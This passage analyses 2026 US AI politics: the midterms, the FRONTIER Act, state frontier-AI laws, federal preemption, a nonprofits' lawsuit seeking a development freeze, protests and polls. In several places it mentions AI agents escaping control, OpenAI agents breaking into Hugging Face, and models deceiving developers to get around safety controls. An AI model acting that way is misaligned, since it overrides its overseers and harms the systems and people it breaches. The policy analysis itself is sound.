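The strongest claims about AI's role come from people who write about AI or want to regulate it. TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win and says it shaped key races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Trahan goes further and calls it obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won.

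Hashim is more cautious, although he covers AI for a living and welcomes attention to the subject. He doesn't think this was "the AI election", and he writes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. His view is compatible with TIME's, because anger over data centers could have moved enough votes to matter in a few close races while most people voted for other reasons.

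The exit polls show that many voters cared about data centers:

- Big majorities opposed building data centers in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).
- A majority told exit pollsters that data centers were a top issue for them, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).
- Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to a Hart Research exit poll publicised by Climate Power, an advocacy group, and reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

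These answers cannot show how people would have voted if nobody had mentioned AI. A lifelong Democrat who sincerely calls data centers a top issue might have voted for the Democrat anyway. Some of the 21-point advantage also probably reflects a general preference for Democrats, who won the national House vote by about 14 points. A party that is well ahead usually leads on most individual issues too.

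Newsweek scored every member of Congress on a scale from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated by the day after the election, 13 were boosters. Showing that their support for AI hurt them would require a comparison with boosters who survived in equally competitive districts. Republicans as a group leaned toward the booster side on data centers, so in a bad year for the party, many of the losers would probably be boosters anyway. Newsweek's Senate figure is weaker still, since it describes two boosters out of five defeated Republicans as 60 percent rather than 40.

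The result has many other possible explanations. Newton thinks voters punished Republicans over high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, and that discontent about the government's embrace of AI also contributed. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Hendrix that people were calling it the affordability election. Chen expected the rejection of Trump to be the election's most lasting theme.

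Alaska shows why AI is unlikely to be the main explanation. In Hanson's account, in which AI plays no part, the Democrat Mary Peltola campaigned on the cost of living, including electricity bills of $1,500 a month in village homes, while her Republican opponent promoted a gas pipeline. Peltola won a state that Trump had carried by 13 points two years before.

AI and living costs were not always separate issues, however. A voter in Georgia or Ohio who blamed a data center for an expensive power bill was voting on both, and Andrews' campaign in South Carolina deliberately linked the two. AI probably hurt Republicans most where people could see it in their neighbourhood or on a bill. There is much less evidence that voters were thinking about rogue agents or superintelligence, which are the nonprofits' concerns.

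*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Huddleston and Gardner 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats separately AI's role in the campaign, voters' decisions on AI questions, and the effect of the results on existing policy debates. The separation is useful because the effect on policy debates does not depend much on the other two. Hashim, who is more favourable to regulation, similarly concludes that the election will affect what happens to AI even if AI did not decide the result.

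### What Democrats plan to do

Democrats agree that they should do something about AI, but they haven't agreed on a programme. Franzen finds "no single Democratic AI mandate" in the results. *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the newly elected Democrats as already preparing many regulations. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

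The most detailed plan from a member of Congress is Trahan's. In the summer of 2026 she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set safety and transparency requirements for frontier developers. She writes that this once felt like the best she could hope for from a Republican Congress and now regards it as a minimum. Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so she would have to reintroduce it in any case. Her updated version would

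- give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest AI companies;
- make developers report near misses as well as critical safety incidents;
- let the government order specific corrections, or order a developer to pause a model, if the developer fails to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk.

Trahan says the update responds partly to the threat of recursive self-improvement, which is also first on the nonprofits' list of unlawful practices. Her solution is much closer to what Amodei had asked for the day before than to what the nonprofits want. Under her proposal, the government would have to find that a company had mishandled a serious risk before it could stop anything, whereas the nonprofits want to stop all five defendants without such a finding about any particular model.

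A rule requiring companies to report near misses would cover cases like the escape of an OpenAI agent in September, which did little harm but exposed a weakness. A rule limited to serious accidents would not have covered the escape, or would have let the company decide whether to disclose it. Aviation regulators collect reports of near-collisions because these also expose weaknesses.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the original FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027. He predicts it will include tough safety standards, mandatory testing, and government approval of the most powerful models. He also expects it to override fewer state laws than the original bill, after the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Congress might also consider strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful.

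Requiring approval before release would be a large change because a government agency would decide when a model is safe enough. Today each company decides for itself, subject to the voluntary White House accord and some state laws. If the agency took six months over each model, it would slow releases even if it eventually approved all of them. Unless the law also covered training, developers could still train new models while they waited, so approval alone would not address the nonprofits' fear of what a company might build and run internally.

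Democrats will also have powers that don't require passing a law. From January, their committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need new forests to supply the paper for all their subpoenas. Congress could ask what OpenAI knew about its agents before the Hugging Face break-in, or what caused the thousands of incidents that developers are reportedly investigating. If committees published the answers, the nonprofits and the states could use them to find evidence for court. Franzen also lists spending negotiations and the power to block nominees among the new majority's tools.

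### Could a frontier-model law pass?

The number of seats matters because an ordinary bill faces two obstacles after it passes the House. A minority in the Senate can usually block it with a filibuster, refusing to end debate unless 60 senators vote to do so. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of the votes in each house.

| | House | Senate |
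|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats from January 2027 | 260 to 262 | 56, including two independents |
| Votes normally needed to pass a bill | 218 | 60 |
| Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees | 0 | 4 |
| Votes needed to override a veto, if everyone votes | 290 | 67 |
| Republican votes needed to override | 28 to 30 | 11 |

The support of four Republican senators looks attainable. Hashim expects Republicans to be more willing to defy Trump after such a defeat. Newsweek's scorecard gives his optimism some independent support, because the two parties' average views were close on AI safety and regulation and split only on data centers. A bill about frontier models might therefore attract more Republicans than a moratorium on data center construction.

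Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, stresses that Trump keeps the veto over any federal legislation. Overriding a veto would be much harder than passing a bill, so Trump's view probably matters more than any senator's. He has treated the AI industry's growth as a national priority and rejected Amodei's slowdown in September. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a law anyway, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him toward the industry. AI companies may also oppose regulation less strongly as they prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2028. But Hashim admits that nothing is certain with Trump.

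Democrats could make it harder for Trump to veto AI rules by attaching them to something he needs, such as a spending bill. That would take some discipline, since they also want to bargain over prices, foreign policy and many other issues. Chen expects progressives and centrists to offer different policies while all claiming to be tough on technology companies, which could make it harder for the party to unite behind one bill.

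Past experience is another reason to doubt that a law will pass within months. Robert Weissman, a co-president of Public Citizen, told Hendrix that Congress was interested in regulating AI for only about six months after ChatGPT appeared. He saw another opening after the election but thought the outcome was "very much up for grabs". Newton compares AI with social media, which Congress debated for years after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation, leaving most of the work to judges and juries. Hashim's forecast that some federal law will pass seems reasonable, but his timetable looks optimistic. A strong law in early 2027 would require the new majority to agree quickly, find Republican votes and persuade a president who has so far preferred voluntary commitments.

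### The election and the date of the lawsuit

No plaintiff appears to have said that the election influenced the timing of the suit. The press seems to have made that link, mainly because the nonprofits sued nine days after the election. Weissman, whose organisation is one of the four plaintiffs, discussed the results publicly six days before the filing. In his opening answer he described a shift in Congress toward corporate accountability and a new willingness to go after large technology companies, but did not present the vote as a reason to go to court.

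The complaint suggests other reasons for the date. The nonprofits rely on incidents that the press reported in September and October, and on the share-sale filing that Anthropic amended on 10 November, so they must have been working on the text until just before they filed it. A 63-page complaint against seven legal entities also takes time to prepare, so they had probably started before anyone knew who would control Congress.

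The plaintiffs may still have had the election in mind. A lawsuit keeps attention on AI during the two months before the new Congress sits, and it gives sympathetic members a reason to hold hearings. It also offers another way to seek a freeze if Trump vetoes a bill, since a president cannot veto a state judge's order. These would be sensible reasons to sue in November, but the plaintiffs have not given them.

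The election results could make the nonprofits' case harder to win. The companies can now answer the argument that nobody else is regulating frontier AI by saying that the new Congress is about to try, and a reluctant judge might see that as a reason to wait. The nonprofits can reply that the legislation is only expected, and that the companies released more capable models within weeks of the election. If Congress does pass a law, its effect on the suit will depend on how far it overrides state law, because the claim for a freeze rests on a California statute.

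## State AI laws, federal preemption and the White House

Congress could end the nonprofits' lawsuit by passing a statute that overrides the California laws they rely on. This is called preemption, and it follows from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which gives valid federal law priority over conflicting state law.

Congress can preempt state law expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws no longer apply, or by implication. A court may find implied preemption if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, if nobody could obey both laws at once, or if the state law would frustrate the purpose of the federal one. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, so for now a state law on the subject has little federal law to conflict with.

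The president cannot override a state AI law by executive order, which only instructs federal agencies. The president can order the Justice Department to sue a state, or order an agency to attach conditions to a grant if a statute allows them, but the state's law stays in force until Congress overrides it or a judge strikes it down.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the best-known state law on frontier models, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly defined as the risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney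 general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

These rules don't limit how capable a developer's models can be. SB 53 requires a developer to write down safety limits and keep to them, but lets the developer choose the limits. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that a company can comply without publishing much of substance. His example is xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, whose framework describes its precautions only in general terms despite Elon Musk's many warnings about human extinction.

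SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July escape happened during a test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it qualified.

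The RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53 by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording closer to SB 53's, and they made the changes in early 2026. The amended act, which applies from January 2027, differs from SB 53 mainly in setting a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creating an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

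Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 and added a requirement for independent audits, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Bullock thinks the audits could become a formality because developers choose and pay the auditors, who will be tempted to compete by causing as little trouble as possible.

None of the three laws imposes anything close to a freeze. The companies may cite SB 53 as evidence that California considered frontier AI and decided to require disclosure instead. Under the *Cel-Tech* decision, plaintiffs cannot use the UCL to challenge conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. But a law that requires companies to disclose a danger does not obviously permit them to create it, so SB 53 is probably not enough to defeat the suit by itself.

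### The December 2025 executive order

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress had refused to act. The Senate had dropped the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the summer of 2025, and Republican leaders failed that autumn to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an order that went after state laws in three ways:

- The attorney general was to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
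- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered most burdensome.
- States with such laws might lose money from a broadband programme and other federal grants.

The White House said it would not target state laws against fraud or those that protect consumers and children. The UCL is a consumer protection law, so the promise as worded covers it, though the White House very probably did not have a freeze on frontier AI in mind.

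The order criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued over that law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May. Federal officials still cited the old version in a July proposal against state AI laws, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

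In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). This support is hard to reconcile with the promise to leave consumer and child protection alone.

In both cases the government supported a company's existing suit. This may be why the Associated Press reported in June, after the Colorado filing, that the White House had given no sign of enforcing the order in court or withholding money. The Justice Department did not say whether the Colorado case was part of the task force's work. It does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

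States were not noticeably deterred. Their legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include companies and academics. Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of the Illinois bill, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent".

### Trump's position in 2026

Trump opposes state regulation more consistently than he opposes federal intervention. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump then signed an order creating voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Senior officials also considered a licensing system like the one for new drugs, according to Bullock.

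On 12 June, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreigners use its new model, Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model from the public. For a while, the federal government thus restricted an existing model more harshly than the nonprofits are asking a court to do, since their order would leave existing models on sale. The restriction evidently did not end the product line, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Bullock objects that the government improvised, using powers never designed for AI and giving the company no due process.

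Trump was much less receptive when the companies asked for rules in September. Two days after Dario Amodei's essay was published, Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) reported that he had played down the need for guardrails. Huamani reports that he called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy" and wondered why companies would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". On 19 September he said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar". Two days later, *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (Bolt, 2026) reported that he had no intention of stifling the technology.

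The task force became the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced in early October (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before the announcement (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). On 6 November, Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, described another new group, which coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and works with Clayton's force. Its stated purpose is to police misuse, and it seems to be separate from the task force that challenges state laws.

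On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and he now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. On 6 November, three days after his party's defeat, he said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and offered to work with states that wanted to expand it (Previty, 2026). This is better understood as support for the AI industry than for the superintelligence that the nonprofits want to forbid. On 28 November Trump (2026) insisted "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" and complained that Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal* still avoided his term.

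When the nonprofits sued, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News described Trump as encouraging companies to police themselves but open to more guardrails. The June restriction on Anthropic makes it believable that he is open to them. But he seems to prefer measures he can impose or lift himself, and a statute or an injunction would give that choice to someone else.

Most Republicans in Washington have followed Trump, with important exceptions. Senator Josh Hawley, who refused the companies an antitrust exemption, has joined a Democrat in proposing that developers put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa wrote a bill to protect AI employees who report serious dangers, even if their company has broken no law. Republicans in the states differ from him more openly. Nearly all Illinois legislators, from both parties, voted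 for the frontier bill, and Republican attorneys general brought most of the state lawsuits against OpenAI.

### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed preemption proposal of 2026 came from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the House members who also introduced the FRONTIER Act that summer. On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Bullock writes that the Mythos announcement persuaded Trahan to support the bill.

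The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and, in exchange, make large developers meet federal requirements modelled partly on SB 53. Auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's AI centre would check twice a year whether each company was following the rules and whether its precautions were adequate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards.

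| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Applies from January 2027 | Not law |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audits | No | No | Twice a year |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per day |
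| Ban on more capable models | No | No | No |

The federal draft is stricter than the state laws, but it would not freeze development either. The government could ask a court to stop a developer from breaking its disclosure rules. But Bullock finds it unclear whether a developer would have to change anything if an auditor judged its precautions inadequate.

### One national rule or many

Supporters of preemption say one set of rules makes more sense because a model built in one state is used in all fifty. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft Great American AI Act, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trump also says that letting states add their own rules is too risky in a race with China.

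The patchwork of differing state rules is so far mostly hypothetical for frontier models. Bullock considers the disclosure rules in the three state laws substantially identical, and a company that writes one good safety framework can presumably use most of it everywhere. The worry about future laws is more reasonable. Florida, other states and the nonprofits are already asking state judges for orders that would in effect apply nationwide, which supporters of a national rule want to avoid.

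A better argument for federal rules is that Washington has more expertise. Bullock points out that the Commerce Department could write detailed standards for auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones, while Illinois has little capacity to supervise technology companies in other states. He also thinks the government should start building that expertise now, because it couldn't create a competent regulator in a few weeks during an emergency.

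Opponents reply that Congress may override state laws that work and then fail to keep up with new dangers. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current "floor" into a "ceiling". States could no longer add protections as new dangers appeared, even if Congress did nothing. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) found that state leaders also feared losing their power to reduce AI's worst effects.

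The Alliance for Secure AI, which became one of the four plaintiffs in November, objected too. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock would accept federal rules on audits, disclosure and incidents replacing state rules on the same subjects. He opposed the draft because it would also stop states from passing stronger laws from 2027 through 2029, when he expects the dangers to be more obvious.

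NetChoice, which represents technology companies, supported the general effort but worried that the audits would expose trade secrets. This leaves little room for compromise, because the companies want lighter duties along with preemption, while the safety groups want to keep the duties and limit how far preemption goes.

### Preemption after the election

Nobody had found that compromise by the election. In mid-September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found more willingness to regulate but no quick route to a law. By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

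*Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) argues that the election result leaves Republicans unable to preempt state AI laws for at least two years, and that those laws will probably multiply. That seems right for a bill that overrides state laws and puts little in their place. Republicans still control the outgoing Congress, but with 53 senators they would need seven more votes to end a filibuster. Democrats have little reason to provide those votes just before taking over.

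A rushed attempt to pass preemption would probably use the defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. Some senators already tried to use it for the antitrust exemption. No preemption law appears to have passed by early December, and it is unclear whether anyone is seriously trying to attach one to the bill.

Preemption could return next year as part of a bargain. Trump can veto whatever the new majorities pass, and overriding state AI laws is one of the few things he has repeatedly asked Congress to do. Democrats who want binding safety rules may have to offer him some preemption. Stricter federal rules would make it easier for them to justify giving up state laws.

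### Would preemption stop this suit?

If Congress had passed the June draft unchanged, the nonprofits' claim would probably have survived its express preemption clause. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the clause does not reach "laws of general applicability, common law remedies, or laws regulating AI use or deployment". The UCL is very general, since it applies to garages and insurers as well as AI companies. California's nuisance statute, written in the nineteenth century, also applies to everyone.

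The companies would answer that the court should look at the order's effect. The draft defines "development" to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release, and a freeze would directly forbid much of that. They could cite *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned California's ban on selling meat from pigs too sick or injured to walk. Federal law already governed how slaughterhouses handled such animals. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it in effect dictated how slaughterhouses operated, and upholding it would have let any state get around federal law by regulating sales instead.

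Bullock expects courts to read the June draft just as practically, so he thinks it would override some laws that nominally regulate only deployment but would force a company to change how it trains a model. His examples, however, are laws about AI or automated decisions. California's meat law was also aimed at a particular industry, unlike the UCL.

*Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) shows why the exact wording of a preemption clause matters. State attorneys general wanted to use general consumer protection laws against misleading airline advertisements. The Supreme Court stopped them because Congress had preempted state laws "relating to" airline fares, and that phrase covered general laws too. The Great American AI Act draft uses the narrower phrase "specifically regulating" and exempts general laws outright. If Congress copied the airline wording into an AI bill, the nonprofits'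 claims would be at serious risk of preemption.

Implied preemption threatens the nonprofits' case more than the express clause does. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver sued Honda for not installing an airbag. The federal safety statute protected common-law claims, but the Supreme Court rejected the suit because regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. An AI company could argue that a federal system of audits and disclosure likewise gives it the choice to develop more capable models if it follows the rules, and that a state judge may not take that choice away. The nonprofits would reply that setting minimum precautions for a dangerous activity does not guarantee a right to carry it out. The outcome would depend largely on whether Congress made its intentions clear.

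The UCL claim would also be more vulnerable if it borrowed an AI-specific law. For example, the nonprofits might accuse a company of breaking SB 53 by making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Congress overrode SB 53, that part of the claim would probably fail too, while a part based on the ordinary computer-crime statute could continue. Relying on old, general laws therefore has a political advantage as well as a legal one, because Congress would find it much harder to exempt one industry from them.

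If the nonprofits won a freeze and a new federal law then made it improper, a judge would normally have to lift or change it, because a freeze governs future conduct. But a three-year preemption law might only postpone the nonprofits' claim, unless Congress renewed the law.

Trump's December order does not block the suit, because it changes neither the UCL nor the law of nuisance. The Justice Department could still send the San Francisco judge a statement supporting the companies, as it supported xAI in Minnesota. It did not appear to have sent one by early December.

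## Protests and public opinion

Three days before the nonprofits sued, about a dozen protesters occupied the lobby of Anthropic's New York office to oppose the company's planned share sale. More protests followed in New York and San Francisco on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. Police arrested 13 people at the three protests. None of the organisers appears to have commented on the lawsuit, although some of their demands resemble those in the suit.

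### The lobby sit-in

The protest at Anthropic's lobby in New York on 9 November was small. Members of Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit took part, as the photographer Pak (2026) reports in *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*. Another dozen or two people marched outside. The police arrived after about 15 minutes and told everyone to leave the lobby. Five protesters stayed, knowing they would be arrested.

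Their banner read "Block the IPO" (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public). They were protesting against AI billionaires and the share sale, and Pak does not mention any demand to stop building more capable models. Blocking the sale might have slowed Anthropic by leaving it less money for computing power, but it would not have slowed the other four companies the nonprofits are suing.

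Tom's Guide presents the five arrests and the lawsuit as signs of the same backlash against AI. That is a fair description of the public mood, but there is no evidence that the protesters and the plaintiffs worked together.

### Two protests on 19 November

The second New York protest took place outside the Nasdaq building in Times Square. Several dozen people attended, according to *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square* (Pak, 2026). New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit returned, joined by the Sunrise Movement (a climate group), ACT UP (which began as an AIDS campaign) and RAD Collective. After the rally, four people sat down in front of the entrance and police arrested them.

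The speakers had very different complaints. A climate activist talked about AI's harm to the environment, a representative of ACT UP talked about its effects on health care, and Aber Kawas, a newly elected state senator, talked about the US military's use of Anthropic's AI in the war with Iran.

*Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another group, Stop Funding Billionaires, which objected to the sale on financial grounds. Many pension and retirement funds track a stock index, so they buy a company's shares automatically once it joins the index. The group fears that early investors will sell at a high price and that teachers and firefighters will bear the losses through their funds if AI shares crash.

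One of the people arrested told Wilkins that the protesters wanted to "freeze reckless AI development" and to deny technology companies a bailout. The call for a freeze resembles the lawsuit, which was a week old by then, but the statement does not mention it. The call also conflicts somewhat with the worry about pensions, because a freeze could cause the fall in share prices that Stop Funding Billionaires fears. The harm to pensioners would be greater once their funds had bought the shares.

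The San Francisco protest was larger and focused more on the dangers of advanced AI. More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street, as Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. Police arrested four people for blocking the front doors, including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI. A police lieutenant said all four would be ticketed, given a court date, and released.

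Pho writes that protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The nonprofits are asking the court for a similar ban. But some protesters wanted Anthropic and its rivals to adopt the ban themselves, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Others were worried about a financial bubble.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", was in the crowd, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a speech. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) describes a mixture of AI researchers and local people.

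At least one other protest took place that autumn. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (8 October 2026) shows a small group outside New York's City Hall before a city council hearing on AI safety. They supported restrictions on AI, but it is unclear who organised the protest.

### What the groups want

Stop AI, which describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation, wants governments to permanently ban AI that is smarter than humans, to prevent human extinction, mass job losses and other harms. Its demand goes further than the lawsuit, which covers five American companies and seeks an order that the court could later lift.

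PauseAI, another protest group, campaigns for an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI until it can be done safely. It prefers lawful demonstrations to blockades. It is unclear whether PauseAI took part in the November protests. Unlike a California court order or a blockade, a treaty would answer the objection that other countries would keep developing AI, but it would need the agreement of governments that have so far shown little interest in a pause.

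The New York groups care mainly about wealth, the climate, pensions and military uses of AI. They blocked an entrance, as Stop AI did, but quite different policies might satisfy them. Higher taxes on AI companies or a ban on military contracts would address some of their complaints but not the risk of losing control of AI. A freeze would address that risk but not those complaints, since existing models could still use electricity and armies could still use them to choose targets.

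None of these groups has any reported ties to the four plaintiffs. Their similar demands can easily be explained without coordination, because people had been making them for years. A few months after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Public Citizen itself published a report calling for a pause on generative AI, which produces text and images, as Common Dreams reported at the time.

Perhaps 200 people in total attended the three November protests, a tiny number compared with the Americans who tell pollsters they are worried about AI. Most people who hold an opinion never protest about it, so surveys are a better guide to how many people want AI slowed or stopped, though their results depend heavily on the question asked.

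### Is AI developing too fast?

The best recent survey on the pace of AI is by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Center interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI in the US was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 percent of Republicans also said "too quickly".

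The center drew its sample at random from a panel designed to represent the country, and reports a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It does not campaign for or against AI.

Other pollsters asked about the pace of AI earlier in the year. Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works mostly for Democrats, ran the largest of these surveys. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) covers one by The Economist and YouGov, and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) covers a poll of voters.

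| Source | Date in 2026 | Respondents | Said AI was moving too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | March | 6,594 people | 57% |
| Tech Newsday, on Economist/YouGov | May | Americans | 71% |
| Gold | September | Voters | 50% |
| Labow, on AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% |

At least half of respondents said "too fast" in every poll, but the share varied by 21 points. The polls do not show whether worry rose or fell during the year. The highest number comes from May, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the two September polls differ by 14 points. Differences in question wording, answer options and who took part probably explain much of the variation.

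Recent news may also have made respondents to the AP-NORC survey more worried than they would have been a month earlier. The interviews began the day after the press reported the break-in at the Australian health database, and OpenAI announced its second training pause while they were still going on.

People who say AI is developing "too fast" have many different worries. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In March, seven in ten respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. A freeze on more capable models might help Theusch a little, but companies could still replace workers with the models they already have.

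Someone can think AI development is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. Dario Amodei, for example, would presumably give the same answer as Theusch, but he considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable.

### Support for rules, a pause or a ban

Support is very broad in polls about rules for AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Sixty-five percent, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

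The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters polled in June wanting a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Majorities of both parties also preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. The institute often publishes polls that favour regulation, and an off switch is easy to support because it seems to have no drawbacks. Engineers may not know how to guarantee one for a system that can copy itself to other computers.

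Fewer polls have asked about stopping development. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in late October opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A September poll covered by Common Dreams found that 68 percent of voters supported a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence, written by Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar. Of the policies polled in 2026, the bill is probably the closest to what the nonprofits want. Few voters would know the bill, though, so their answers depended largely on how the pollster summarised it.

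Common Dreams reported in mid-September on a poll in which 63 percent of Americans feared that AI could end humanity (*Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described similar results from a Politico poll, which may well be the same survey. People can fear that AI *could* end humanity and still think it very unlikely, so the poll result does not show that 63 percent would accept the drawbacks of a freeze.

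### Public Citizen's headline

Public Citizen, one of the four plaintiffs, has published an article called *Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately*, but the polls it has collected elsewhere support a weaker claim. If the title were true, the nonprofits could say that they were asking the court for something most Americans already want.

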